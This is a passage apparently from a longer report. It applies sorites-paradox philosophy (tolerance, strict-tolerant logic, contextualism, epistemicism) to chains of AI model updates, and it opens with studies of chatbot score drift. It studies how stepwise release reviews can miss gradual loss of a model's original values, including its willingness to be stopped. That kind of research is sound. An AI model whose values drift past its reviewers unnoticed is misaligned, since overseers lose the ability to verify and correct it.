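*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tracked five chatbot set-ups from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using the chat interfaces that ordinary users see: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Twice a day, each set-up scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. These scores depend on factual beliefs as well as values, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

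Leaving Mistral aside, each chatbot's scores for the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the order of the actions in the prompt, which changed only between days. The difference between consecutive days is therefore the fairer baseline for slow change. Scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, only 0.06 to 0.14 more than scores from consecutive days. A daily change of 0.4 points in the same direction would have covered the whole ten-point scale in that time. Most of the day-to-day difference is evidently noise that does not accumulate.

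These figures somewhat understate the underlying change, because independent noise and drift add as squares. For example, if the average difference rises from 0.4 to 0.5 points, the underlying shift is roughly √(0.5² − 0.4²), or 0.3 points. That is still smaller than the gap between different models, whose scores for the same action on the same day were 0.67 to 0.88 points apart (excluding the comparison between the two Opus settings).

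Mistral's chatbot seemed to drift the most, mainly because of a single change on 27 September, the fifteenth day, when Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The average size of the chatbot's scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 before the move to 2.50 after it. The average difference between two days' scores rose smoothly, from 0.67 points for consecutive days to about 1.0 for days 25 days apart. A single jump can produce a smooth curve like this because days further apart are more likely to fall on either side of it. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans the jump, compared with 10 of the 20 pairs that are ten days apart and all five pairs that are 25 days apart. Distinguishing a jump from a gradual change requires looking at the scores in date order.

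Vasilyev found two other sudden changes, both of which reversed. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff than usual, wrote longer comments, and rated the reforms as less beneficial. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave more neutral scores than usual in both settings, and the scores returned to normal from the release day. Comparing only the first and last days would have missed both changes.

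The chatbots could search the web, so news could also explain any change in their answers, especially in the weeks before the US midterm elections. News fits the sudden changes poorly, though. Mistral's coincided with a change of service. Sonnet's answers returned to normal for one day in the middle of its unusual spell, which suggests that Anthropic was switching between two models or configurations. The slow growth over 25 days is harder to explain. Vasilyev had no unchanging model for comparison, so the study can't separate the effect of news from that of small changes to the models. One could separate them by asking a saved model with fixed weights the same questions every day, with and without web search.

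A month is also short. Vasilyev mentions a longer study in which Nogueira and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found that the political answers drifted slightly to the right, often around new releases.

### Drift that levels off within a conversation

Drift does seem to stop growing in one setting, conversations in which a model gradually departs from its original instructions. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured this departure as the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation and goal. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while new messages asked for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated around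 a certain level.

Dongre and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the change from one turn to the next, where D_t is the divergence at turn t:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

The correcting pattern in the previous section has the same form, with a = 1 and b = −0.1, and levels off at −a/b, or 10 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted values were 29.2 and −1.43, so the fitted level is about 20.4. The researchers interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back. However, b would also be close to −1 if the divergence at each turn varied at random around a fixed average, because an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one. Five of the six fitted values are between −0.96 and −1.43, so the evidence for a restoring force is weak. Under either interpretation, the divergence did not build up over these short conversations. Reminding the models of their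 goal lowered the average divergence in the shop and airline tasks by 6% to 12%.

Updates lack most of what could keep a conversation from drifting. During a conversation, a model's weights stay the same and its original instructions remain in the text it receives. An update changes the weights, and the next update starts from the changed version. Dongre and colleagues also measured every turn against an outside model with a fixed goal, whereas a stepwise check has no fixed point of comparison. They distinguish the loss of context they studied from "alignment drift", a departure from intended policies or values. The SafeAnchor scores, which come from successive changes to a model's weights, were still falling by nearly two points a round when the experiment ended. The finding about conversations may apply better to updates that change only what a system remembers, provided that its original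 instructions stay in the prompt.

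## Deciding whether a small update can ever make the difference

A reviewer who passed all five SafeAnchor versions on a three-point margin would be assuming that a drop of less than three points never separates a version with the original values from one without them. This assumption is an instance of the tolerance principle. Anyone who accepts the principle has to explain where the sorites argument goes wrong, while rejecting it requires explaining why it is so hard to doubt.

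### Wright's reasons, and how far they apply to scores

The British philosopher Crispin Wright gave tolerance its name in the 1970s. He argued that vague terms seem to be tolerant because of how people learn and use them. People decide whether something is a heap by looking at it, but if a single grain could make the difference, they would have to count. People also learn such terms from examples. A child who learns "red" from things that adults point out must later apply the word from memory. Nobody remembers a shade well enough to tell it from one that is barely different, so the child could hardly have learned a boundary between two such shades. Wright also argued that because words like "child" and "adult" carry rights and duties, it seems unreasonable to make those rights and duties depend on a moment's difference in age.

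If the rules that speakers follow include tolerance, the sorites argument shows that those rules are inconsistent. Wright took this as a reason to doubt that speakers follow the kind of rules one would infer from how they learn and use a word. Van Rooij is more willing to keep the principle of tolerance, which he treats as part of what makes a term vague. Like Wright, Michael Dummett and Hans Kamp, he thinks having borderline cases is not enough to make a term vague.

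A test score weakens the argument from casual observation, because evaluators count answers and, with enough questions, can tell 87% from 86%. In the invented chain, M8 meets the standard "candour of at least 87%" and M9 does not, so that standard is not tolerant. But the argument from learning still has force for the phrase "has the original values", because people learn what candour is from examples of candid and evasive answers, not from percentages. The score is only evidence about whether that phrase applies.

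Measurement error also makes numerical descriptions somewhat tolerant of small differences. Van Rooij points out that "1.45 metres long" and "1.50 metres long" exclude each other when read exactly, but with a large enough margin of error both can fit the same stick. Similarly, a candour test with 200 items can rarely distinguish 90% from 89%. However, this tolerance shrinks as the test grows, and it concerns only what a reviewer can detect, so an undetected fall may still make a difference.

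The argument from consequences is the weakest of the three here. Many legal systems grant adult rights at an exact age, and people accept this because the law needs a cutoff. Similarly, it can be sensible for a developer to release an 87% version and withhold an 86% one, even if the cutoff is arbitrary.

Some philosophers doubt that speakers are committed to tolerance. *Contextualism and the Principle of Tolerance* argues that other plausible principles about the use of vague terms together greatly weaken the inclination to accept it. Release reviewers probably believe that enough small falls in the same direction must eventually matter, and that belief weighs against tolerance.

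### Which differences have to be small

The tolerance principle covers only differences in the respects that decide whether the term applies. For values, these are differences in behaviour. The principle therefore doesn't by itself support a developer who argues that an update preserved a model's values because it changed very few weights. That argument also assumes that small changes to weights bring small changes in behaviour, and Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues found that this can fail badly. The amount of training data is no safer a measure, because the content of the data seems to matter more. Conversely, a developer could retrain a model from scratch, change every weight, and get a system that behaves almost exactly like the old one.

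Two versions that are similarly candid may also differ greatly in other behaviour. So when a version passes its stepwise check and then behaves very differently in use, the more likely explanation is that the check covered too few kinds of behaviour or too few situations. Such a case does not refute the tolerance principle.

That way out is not available in the invented chain, because M12 and M13 differ, by stipulation, by one point of candour and in nothing else that matters. Under the tolerance principle, one of them cannot have the original values while the other lacks them.

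### A logic that keeps the principle

*Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2012) builds on van Rooij's proposal to develop a logic that accepts the tolerance principle but limits how far one can chain it. In its example, someone first draws the best sharp line he can between tall and not-tall people, and may then adjust his verdict on any individual. A person just below the line looks so similar to one just above it that calling both tall is reasonable. A person far below the line does not look similar to anyone above it, so there is no such reason to call that person tall.

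This gives two further ways for a term to apply, besides falling on the right side of the line:

- A version *strictly* has the original values if every version similar to it is on the "yes" side of the line.
- A version *tolerantly* has the original values if at least one version similar to it is on the "yes" side.

Suppose two versions count as similar if their scores are at most one point apart, so every version is similar to itself. Suppose also that a developer provisionally draws the line between M12 and M13.

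| Version | Versions similar to it | Side of the line | Strictly has the values | Tolerantly has the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M10 | M9, M10, M11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M11 | M10, M11, M12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M12 | M11, M12, M13 | Yes | No | Yes |
| M13 | M12, M13, M14 | No | No | Yes |
| M14 | M13, M14, M15 | No | No | No |

The versions before M10 get the same classification as M10, and those after M14 get the same classification as M14. M12 and M13 are the borderline versions. In this logic, a version also tolerantly *lacks* the values whenever it does not strictly have them, so M12 and M13 each tolerantly have and tolerantly lack them. If one reviewer approves M12 and another rejects it, both verdicts are acceptable by the tolerant standard.

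An argument is valid in this logic if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true. The premises therefore have to meet a higher standard than the conclusion, and this is what limits the chain:

1. M11 strictly has the original values, so every version similar to it is on the "yes" side. M12 is similar to M11, so M12 is on the "yes" side.
2. M13 is similar to M12. Since M12 is on the "yes" side, M13 tolerantly has the original values.
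3. M14 is similar to M13, but M13 is on the "no" side. So are M14 itself and M15, so M14 does not have the values even tolerantly.

Each step lowers the verdict by one grade, from strict to merely on the right side of the line, and then to tolerant, so after two steps no lower grade is left. Cobreros and colleagues prove that two steps always work, and they use a series of four cases with the same pattern as M11 to M14 to show that three can fail. A later paper, *Tolerant reasoning* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2021), describes the limit more loosely, saying that one may appeal to tolerance only once. One step is the exact limit for two related logics, one in which the premises need only be on the right side of the line and another in which the conclusion must be.

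The width of the borderline region depends on what counts as similar. With the two-point margin of the stepwise check, M11 to M14 would all be borderline. Two steps could then lead from M10 to M14, but the limit would still be two steps.

The same definitions apply to the original sorites argument, which has forty "if" premises. A conditional is tolerantly true unless its first part is strictly true and its second part is not even tolerantly true. No neighbouring pair in the table fits that description, so all forty conditionals are tolerantly true, and in this sense the logic keeps the tolerance principle. For a conditional to be strictly true, its second part must be strictly true whenever its first part is tolerantly true. The three conditionals that lead to M12, M13 and M14 fail this test. The sorites argument is therefore valid, but it establishes nothing about M40, because premises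 must be strictly true and three of these are not.

### What one approval supports

Suppose a reviewer knows only that M0 strictly has the original values and that each version is similar to the next. The logic then guarantees that M1 and M2 tolerantly have those values, but it guarantees nothing about M3. In the example, M3 does strictly have them, but a reviewer can learn this only by finding where M3 lies relative to the line, which requires comparing M3 with M0.

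In ordinary release practice, a reviewer approves M13 because it closely resembles M12, then uses M13 as the starting point for judging M14. This treats a lenient approval as if it were a strict one. To avoid this, reviewers can record the basis of each approval. An approval based on a direct comparison, with a margin of more than one step, can support the next two versions. An approval based only on resemblance to the previous version should not start a new chain.

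One can object that the logic only moves the boundary. In the table, tolerant truth stops sharply between M13 and M14, and strict truth stops sharply between M11 and M12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to three-valued theories, that vagueness no more suggests two sharp boundaries than one. Cobreros and colleagues concede part of this. Their borderline region has exact limits, and they say they account only for the first level of vagueness, not for the vagueness of "borderline" itself.

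The objection shows that the logic can't be used to find the point where the original values end. This matters less to a reviewer than it may seem, because the two-step limit holds wherever the developer draws the provisional line, and the reviewer can apply it without believing that the line marks anything real.

### Whether giving up the chain costs too much

Mathematicians, lawyers and auditors all build long arguments from shorter ones, so the claim that valid steps may not add up to a valid argument is a serious one. Dummett held that transitivity is essential to any notion of proof. Cobreros and colleagues reply with a proof method for their logic that validates exactly the arguments their definitions count as valid. They also keep every argument that is valid in classical logic. Chains can break only where they rely on similarity more than once, so a calculation of sample sizes or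 a proof about a region of safe weights is unaffected. They add that people already seem to reason this way about a sorites series, accepting each step and refusing the conclusion. In *Keeping Vague Score*, Carter reaches a non-transitive logic from an account of how speakers accept and reject statements, and argues that such a logic is plausible even before one considers the technical details.

Under these replies, a safety report that cites an earlier report's conclusion must also state whether that verdict was strict or tolerant, because "M13 has the original values" doesn't show which it was, and the two support different inferences. This mostly means more record-keeping. A few chained arguments are also lost, but that seems acceptable, since they would otherwise lead us to certify M40.

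The later paper also considers a rival to the two-step limit that keeps the whole chain but makes its conclusion provisional. A reviewer may conclude from forty similar pairs that M40 has the original values, but must withdraw that conclusion if contrary evidence appears. People often reason this way, as when a traveller who finds no direct flight in a timetable assumes there is none until someone mentions one. The method works well when contrary evidence would probably have come to light by itself. In an update chain, the most important contrary evidence would come from a direct comparison with M0. If nobody makes that comparison, the provisional conclusion stands for as long as the chain continues. The two-step limit is safer because it makes the missing comparison a reason to stop.

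### Standards that move with the comparison

Contextual accounts give a different explanation of why each step seems harmless. They hold that the standard for applying a vague term shifts with what the speaker is considering. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, argues that the standard shifts within a single conversation, even after everyone has settled what to compare with what. He also argues that in some cases a competent speaker can either apply the term or not.

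Kamp proposed an early version in 1981. He treated a context as the set of statements the speaker has already accepted. Once a reviewer has accepted that M12 has the original values, the statement that M13 has them is true in that context, because the two are so similar. Each of the forty conditionals is true when the reviewer reaches it. But the general claim that covers them all is false, because adding it to the context would require the reviewer to give opposite verdicts on the same version.

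Diana Raffman explains the paradox by distinguishing between judging a pair and judging one case alone. If a reviewer considers M12 and M13 together, she should classify them the same way. According to Raffman, people confuse this true claim with a false one about versions considered singly, and only the false one leads to the paradox. A reviewer who sees neighbouring versions side by side will therefore answer "same" all forty times. Those answers may all be correct, but they don't establish whether M40, considered alone, has the original values.

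Delia Graff Fara's account appeals to the drawbacks of distinguishing similar cases. Someone choosing a cherry tree for a garden has little reason to distinguish two trees of nearly equal height, and even less while comparing those two. The chooser treats them as the same for present purposes, so if one counts as tall, so does the other. Release reviewers face similar drawbacks, since rejecting M13 after approving M12 may waste weeks of training over one point. On Fara's view, there is a sharp boundary at any given time, but it moves with the speaker's interests and is never between the two cases being considered.

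Van Rooij illustrates how a choice of comparisons can fix a boundary. Comparison with a third version can separate two neighbours, as M0 separated M2 from M3 under the two-point margin. Suppose again that versions one point apart are similar, and that a reviewer compares versions only with M11 and M14. Among the four versions from M11 to M14, these comparisons separate only one pair of neighbours, M12 and M13, so the natural boundary is between them. If the reviewer used other versions for comparison, the boundary might be somewhere else.

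As van Rooij describes Haim Gaifman's proposal, it makes sense to apply a vague term to a group only if there is a clear gap between the members that have the property and those that lack it. M0, M5, M20 and M40 have such a gap between M5, which scores 90%, and M20, which scores 75%. No version on one side closely resembles a version on the other, so the tolerance principle holds within this group and does no harm. The full series has no gap, so Gaifman would advise against using the term to divide it. An auditor looking back over a finished chain can follow this advice by choosing a few well-separated versions, but a developer deciding whether to release M12 can't.

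### The forced march through the versions

The forced march tests these accounts by making a reviewer give a verdict on every version in turn, without the option of not answering. A competent reviewer says "yes" to M0 and "no" to M40, so she has to switch somewhere along the series.

Under the strict-tolerant logic, with the provisional line after M12, she should say "yes" up to M11 and "no" from M14. She may give either answer for M12 and M13. She can approve M12 and reject M13 without contradicting herself, because M12 tolerantly has the values and M13 tolerantly lacks them. Her approval of M12 is too weak to commit her to approving M13.

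Raffman describes the same moment as a change in the reviewer, like seeing an ambiguous drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. When the reviewer switches to "no" at M13, her standard shifts, and M12 now seems to her to lack the values too. She has given M12 two verdicts under different standards, but she has never judged M12 and M13 differently at the same time.

The two explanations differ on whether the developer should keep M12, the version already in use, if M13 fails its review. Under the strict-tolerant logic, the approval of M12 can stand. On Raffman's account, the reviewer who has just rejected M13 would now reject M12 too, so the developer should ask her to review M12 again before deciding to keep it.

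Van Rooij thinks that contextual accounts face a dilemma. If the standard shifts to accommodate each new pair, it eventually reaches M40, and the reviewer approves a version that plainly lacks the original values. If it stops shifting, it leaves an unnatural cut-off between two versions that are practically alike. Fara can accept the second option, since she believes in a sharp boundary and only denies that anyone can find it by looking. Shapiro can reply that where a competent speaker may go either way, stopping is a decision that needs no hidden fact to justify it. But the first option is a real danger, because a reviewer whose standard adapts to every new version could approve all forty.

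Another common objection is that Raffman's account explains the forced march but not the paradox itself. The forty scores and the argument about them exist whether or not anybody reviews the versions, so a change in a reviewer's inclinations can't be the flaw in the argument. The objection seems right if the account is meant as a general solution. It matters less for release decisions, which are forced marches, but it does matter for a certificate, because a customer who reads that M12 has the original values was not present when the reviewer's standard shifted and needs to know which standard the reviewer used.

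Jason Stanley raised an objection to explaining the paradox by shifts in context, and it applies to release logs too. Someone can write "M1 has the original values, and so does M2, and so does M3", and continue to the last version. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" has to refer to the same time for both people. If vague terms worked like "now", the standard for having the original values could not shift partway through the log, so context could not explain this form of the paradox. Raffman answers that vague terms work differently. In "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", the standard of bigness changes between the two halves. The example is convincing, but it also means that the standard can change unnoticed in a long sentence about forty versions.

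Fara's explanation depends on the reviewer caring about the effort of telling neighbouring versions apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for the explanation to work, this interest must always outweigh others, such as an interest in where the boundary lies. It may well do so for a busy release team. But an outside auditor's job is to find the point at which a series has gone too far, so Fara's explanation fits the auditor less well. This is a reason to give the question to someone who would not be set back by a rejected version.

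In *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, Tzouvaras (2026) defines an imperceptibly changing object as one about which an observer never changes their verdict between two consecutive moments of watching. The verdict can therefore change only across an interruption in watching. Because this is a consequence of the definition, it doesn't show that real reviewers never change their verdict while watching closely. But it suggests why someone who last looked at M8 and returns at M16 may see a change that a colleague who followed every version has missed.

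A developer can test contextual accounts. If a reviewer's standard shifts with the comparison, her verdicts on borderline versions should depend on the order in which she sees them. The developer could remove the version numbers and present the same answers in forward, reverse and shuffled order, once with M0's answers on display and once without. If M12 passes in one order and fails in another, the reviewer's verdict on it depends partly on the procedure. Keeping M0's answers in view should reduce the effect, because the reviewer can then compare every version with the same baseline.

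Under either account, a reviewer still has to stop somewhere, and neither account identifies the right place. But both answer a complaint she will hear when she stops, that nothing important changed between M12 and M13. She can agree with this without having to find a fault in the last update, because her reason for stopping is the distance from M0, to which all thirteen updates contributed equally.

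## Treating the boundary as real but unknown

The strict-tolerant logic and the contextual accounts leave the reviewer to choose where to stop, whereas epistemicism holds that there is a correct place to stop and that she cannot find it. On this view, one of the updates that produced M9 to M16 created the first version without the original values, and nobody can know which. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) describes the view as denying any real indeterminacy between red and not red, or between bald and not bald. The dividing lines are completely sharp, and vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie.

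### Why classical logic requires a boundary

Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, so each version either has the original values or does not. M0 has them and M40 does not. By the least number principle, every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. There is therefore a first version without the original values, and the version just before it still has them. This holds however small the updates are.

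It is hard to avoid a boundary by rejecting the sorites argument. The general claim "whenever a version has the original values, the next one does too" implies forty plausible conditionals, but it also implies that if M0 has the original values, so does M40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* credits the logician George Boolos with observing that absurd consequences of this second kind are reason enough to reject the general claim. In classical logic, though, rejecting it means accepting that some version has the original values and its successor lacks them.

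Williamson's main reason for keeping classical logic is that mathematicians use it with great success, according to *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (Domosławski, 2022), which reviews three decades of debate about epistemicism. Williamson also thinks people are better at logic than at philosophy. If the best logic conflicts with a hunch about what ordinary words can do, he would give up the hunch.

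He also argues from the principle that a statement is true if what it states is so, and false if it is not. M12 either has the original values or lacks them, so the statement "M12 has the original values" is either true or false. A reviewer who signs it has therefore signed something true or something false, even if informed judges cannot say which.

Critics reply that this leaves no room for a statement that is neither fully true nor fully false. Wright also rejects the argument, in a later chapter again titled *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. Others accept the logic but deny that any particular version is the first without the original values, because the phrase can be made precise in several acceptable ways. The argument from logic strongly supports the sentence "there is a first version without the original values", but it gives weaker support for a hidden fact about which version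 that is.

### What a reviewer can know

Epistemicists also have to explain why nobody can find the boundary. Williamson's explanation starts from the idea that someone knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. If someone reads a clock that stopped at seven, and it is exactly seven, they have a true belief but don't know the time, since a minute later the same belief would have been false.

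Domosławski adapts the point to measurement. A man measures a tree carefully and finds that it is exactly ten times as tall as his yardstick is long. But the stick came from a sloppy maker whose sticks vary in length, and with a longer one he would have concluded that the tree was nine yards high. So he doesn't know that it is ten yards high. Williamson thinks the meanings of vague words vary in a similar way. If people had used "the same values" slightly more strictly, the boundary would have come a little earlier in the chain, and the reviewer wouldn't have noticed the difference.

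Suppose that M12 is in fact the last version with the original values, and that judgement is reliable only to within two versions. The margin-for-error principle for this case is

$$K(M_k) \Rightarrow V(M_{k+2})$$

where V(M_k) means that version k has the original values and K(M_k) means that the reviewer knows it has them. She can know this of M10, because M12 has them too. She can't know it of M11, because M13 lacks them. If she believes that M11 has the original values, she is right by luck. From the other direction, she can know that M15 lacks them, because M13 already does. That leaves M11 to M14 beyond her knowledge, the same four versions that the strict-tolerant logic counts as borderline when similarity means two points.

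Knowing that she knows requires a second margin. To know that she knows about M_k, she must also know about M_{k+2}, so M_{k+4} must have the original values. She can meet this condition only up to M8. She can know that M9 and M10 have the original values, but she can't know that she knows it.

The second margin also prevents a new sorites argument. If she knows that M8 has the original values, it follows that M10 has them too, but it doesn't follow that she knows M10 does. To infer that from the margin principle, she would first have to know that she knows M8 has them. Each further step requires another level of knowing that she knows. Raffman and Hyde, in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, report Williamson's claim that margin-for-error principles, unlike tolerance principles, create no paradox.

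With these numbers, the reviewer can have only six levels of knowledge that even M0 has the original values. Mario Gómez-Torrente objected that some truths are too obvious for any such limit, and that M0 has its own values seems to be one of them. Williamson answers that even when something is true by definition, it needn't be true by definition that anyone knows it. His reply is reasonable, and no release decision depends on a seventh level.

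### Doubts about the margins

The second margin is less secure than the first. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that a margin for error applies to what someone learns from one inexact observation, not to everything they know. If so, a reviewer with good independent evidence of her own reliability might know that she knows about M10. Cohen's argument is about perception, so applying it to the meaning of a phrase needs further argument.

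Even a single margin may not apply in every case. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the case for margins fails when the value in question would have been the same in all nearby situations. Domosławski discusses an invented case, from Adam Sennet, that raises a similar problem for the theory. An all-knowing linguist called Barney keeps the boundary of "rich" at $40,000 by cancelling the effect of any use that would shift it, yet his neighbours still find the word vague. A standards body could, in principle, do the same for "the original values". The boundary could not then easily have been elsewhere, but reviewers would be no better at finding it, so shifts in usage can't fully explain their ignorance. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant Williamson his sharp boundaries for most of their paper and still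 find his explanation of the ignorance unsatisfactory.

In his later chapter, Wright complains that the explanation covers too little. A margin accounts for ignorance near the boundary, but people are unsure throughout the borderline region. In the invented chain, a margin of two versions on either side of the boundary covers M11 to M14, but the judges also hesitate over M9, M10 and M15. An epistemicist could say that the judges know the answer for those three without knowing that they know it. Or the margin might be four versions, which would cover all three but also M16, about which the judges have no doubt. We can infer the margin's width only from the judges' hesitation, so the theory can be made to fit almost any pattern of hesitation.

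Sorensen also believes in sharp boundaries, but he thinks Williamson's margins fail for complex descriptions. A reviewer knows, for example, that "has the original values or is M13" fits M13. If knowledge always required a description to fit the version two places later, this one would have to fit M15, which it doesn't. In *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007), Williamson replies that Sorensen has the wrong principle. Knowledge requires that the description would still fit M13 if its words had meant something slightly different, and it would. The simple rule about M_{k+2} is a shortcut that works for "has the original values" because a stricter meaning and a larger gap have the same effect. Sorensen's own explanation of why the boundary is unknown is that nothing makes a borderline statement true or false, so an investigator has nothing to discover.

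### The probability that one update crossed the boundary

If the boundary is an unknown fact, a reviewer can assign probabilities to where it lies. Suppose the largest gap from M0 that still counts as the same values is equally likely to be any whole number of points from 8 to 15. Version M_k has the original values if that gap is at least k points, so for M8 to M16 the probability that it does is (16 − k)/8.

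| Version | Probability that it has the original values | Chance that this update lost them, judged at M0 | The same chance if the previous version had them |
|---|---|---|---|
| M8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| M9 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| M10 | 75% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| M11 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| M12 | 50% | 12.5% | 20% |
| M13 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| M14 | 25% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| M15 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
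| M16 | 0% | 12.5% | 100% |

Exactly one of the eight updates from M8 to M16 crosses the boundary. Judged at M0, each update has an 87.5% chance of being harmless, but the chance that all eight are harmless is zero. Multiplying the eight chances together would wrongly give about 34%, because the risks aren't independent.

Smaller updates make each step look safer without changing the result. If the same fall took 80 updates of a tenth of a point, each would be 98.75% likely to be harmless, but the last version would still certainly lack the original values. On this account, the tolerance principle seems true because people round such small chances down to zero. Sorensen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, illustrates the mistake with bets. Suppose a reviewer thinks no single update could be the boundary. She should be happy to sell eight tickets for $1 each, one for each update, with each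 ticket paying $100 if its update is the boundary. She would collect $8 and owe $100, and the buyer wouldn't have to show which ticket won.

The last column gives the chance that each update loses the original values, given that the version before it still had them. This chance rises at every step, but a stepwise check can't establish whether the previous version still had the original values. The column also explains why the late conditionals in the sorites argument are misleading. "If M15 has the original values, so does M16" is 87.5% likely to be true in classical logic, which counts a conditional as true whenever its first part is false, and M15 probably lacks the original values. But anyone who learned that M15 had them could be certain that M16 did not.

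Equal probabilities are only a convenient assumption. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates "tall" with a threshold that varies along a bell curve around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the term applies to a man of 185 cm with a probability of about 84%. *Vagueness* does not treat this curve as a guess about a hidden fact, but a similar curve could be used that way for the update chain. If it were centred on 12 points with a standard deviation of 2, M10 would have about an 84% chance of having the original values, compared with 75% in the table. A developer could estimate such a curve by asking many judges where they would draw the line. Their answers would show how much usage varies, but they could still misplace the boundary, because all the judges could be too lenient.

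The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the margins. If the judges know that M8 has the original values, and the margin is two versions, then M10 must have them too, yet its probability in the table is only 75%. The judges could correct the table only if they were also aware that they had this knowledge about M8.

Some philosophers doubt that these probabilities make sense. Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold of old age. Stephen Schiffer thinks that uncertainty due to vagueness doesn't follow the usual rules of probability. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer says, one should be as confident that he is both as one is of each separately. Suppose a developer tracks two values, and a version has a 50% chance of keeping its original candour and, independently, a 50% chance of keeping its original willingness to be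 stopped. The usual calculation gives a 25% chance that it has kept both, while Schiffer's approach gives 50%. The lower figure is more prudent for a safety decision. The argument about the eight updates still holds if Schiffer is right, because everyone agrees that M8 has the original values and M16 does not, which contradicts full confidence that all eight updates preserve them.

### What could fix so exact a boundary

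The most common objection to epistemicism is that nothing could put the boundary in one exact place. Williamson answers that the way people use a word determines its meaning, including where it stops applying. "The same values" is a difficult case for him because few people have applied the phrase to successive versions of a language model, and even fewer were thinking of a 12-point fall in candour when they did.

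Domosławski compares usage to the spin of a roulette wheel. The wheel's construction explains why the ball always lands in exactly one slot, but explaining why it landed on 17 would require every detail of the spin. Similarly, logic and the nature of truth might guarantee a boundary, while careless usage determines where it falls. The comparison shows that imprecise causes can have exact results. It will persuade only people who already accept the argument from logic, because critics doubt that language has anything like the wheel's slots.

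Williamson also has a reply to rivals who believe in a separate borderline region. Everyone agrees that usage makes "has the original values" true of M2, and these rivals must also think that usage fixes where the borderline region begins. If usage can do that, it can presumably fix a single boundary. This is a fair point against theories with exact borderline regions, but it shows only that they share the problem.

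Where usage seems evenly balanced, Williamson suggests that a description is false by default. Suppose someone stipulates that every number above 15 is "nice" and every number below 13 is not. The stipulation doesn't cover 13, 14 and 15, so by default they are not nice. If the judges' agreement were all there was to usage, this rule would make it false that M9 to M15 have kept the original values, which would put the boundary in the update chain just after M8. But one could equally start from the description "has changed its values", which would also be false of M9 to M15 by default, and the boundary would then fall just after M15. Domosławski considers a similar problem about patches between orange and red, and answers that fixing the boundary of one term fixes the boundary of the other. That is true, but it doesn't settle which term to start with.

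John Burgess has attacked this part of Williamson's theory at length. Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, finds Burgess's arguments largely correct and repairs one faulty example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diana Raffman adds that the rule leading from usage to boundaries must itself be unknowable, because one could confirm a proposed rule only by checking that it gave the right boundaries.

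Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, argues that much of the resistance to this view comes from assuming that all truths must be accessible to us from truths of some favoured kind. Someone who has read every answer M12 gave, and who understands the phrase "the original values", may feel that nothing could still be hidden. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, disagrees, because understanding a statement doesn't reveal whether it is true. He is right that failing to find a boundary doesn't prove there is none, but that defends the theory without providing evidence for it. It is hard to believe that usage of such a new phrase has already picked out a single version as the boundary.

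### Ignorance that more testing can remove

Much of a reviewer's uncertainty has nothing to do with vagueness. Sorensen distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if the result is inconclusive, check a weight-for-height chart. What counts as relative can also change. Detectives could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a crime until they learned that twins have different fingerprints.

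Sampling error in an update chain is of the removable kind, since a larger test reduces it. The invented chain has no sampling error, yet its judges still can't classify M9 to M15. According to epistemicism, further testing of candour wouldn't help them. A version that looks borderline may only be poorly tested, so a reviewer shouldn't assume too early that more testing won't help.

A reviewer's own habits can cause a third kind of uncertainty, which a good procedure may reduce. In *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, Baumgaertner compares two simple classifiers for "middle-aged". Both start with the examples 40, 47 and 50 and accept any age within five years of that range, so their upper limit is 55. One keeps the same examples throughout. The other adds every case it accepts to its examples, so accepting someone aged 53 raises its limit to 58. Baumgaertner proves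 that the second kind of classifier can locate its own boundary only roughly, even if the boundary is sharp at every moment, because each case it accepts during the search can move the boundary.

A reviewer who treats every approved version as a new example of the original values is in the same position. If she starts with M0 and accepts anything within 8 points of her lowest example, approving M1 extends her limit to M9, and approving versions up to M8 extends it to M16. Keeping M0 as the only example holds the limit at M8. Baumgaertner assumes that people can't decide to stop updating their categories, so a written rule is likely to be more reliable than a reviewer's resolve. Updating lets a classifier adapt to a changing environment, but a reviewer checking for change needs a fixed standard.

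### How far short of the boundary to stop

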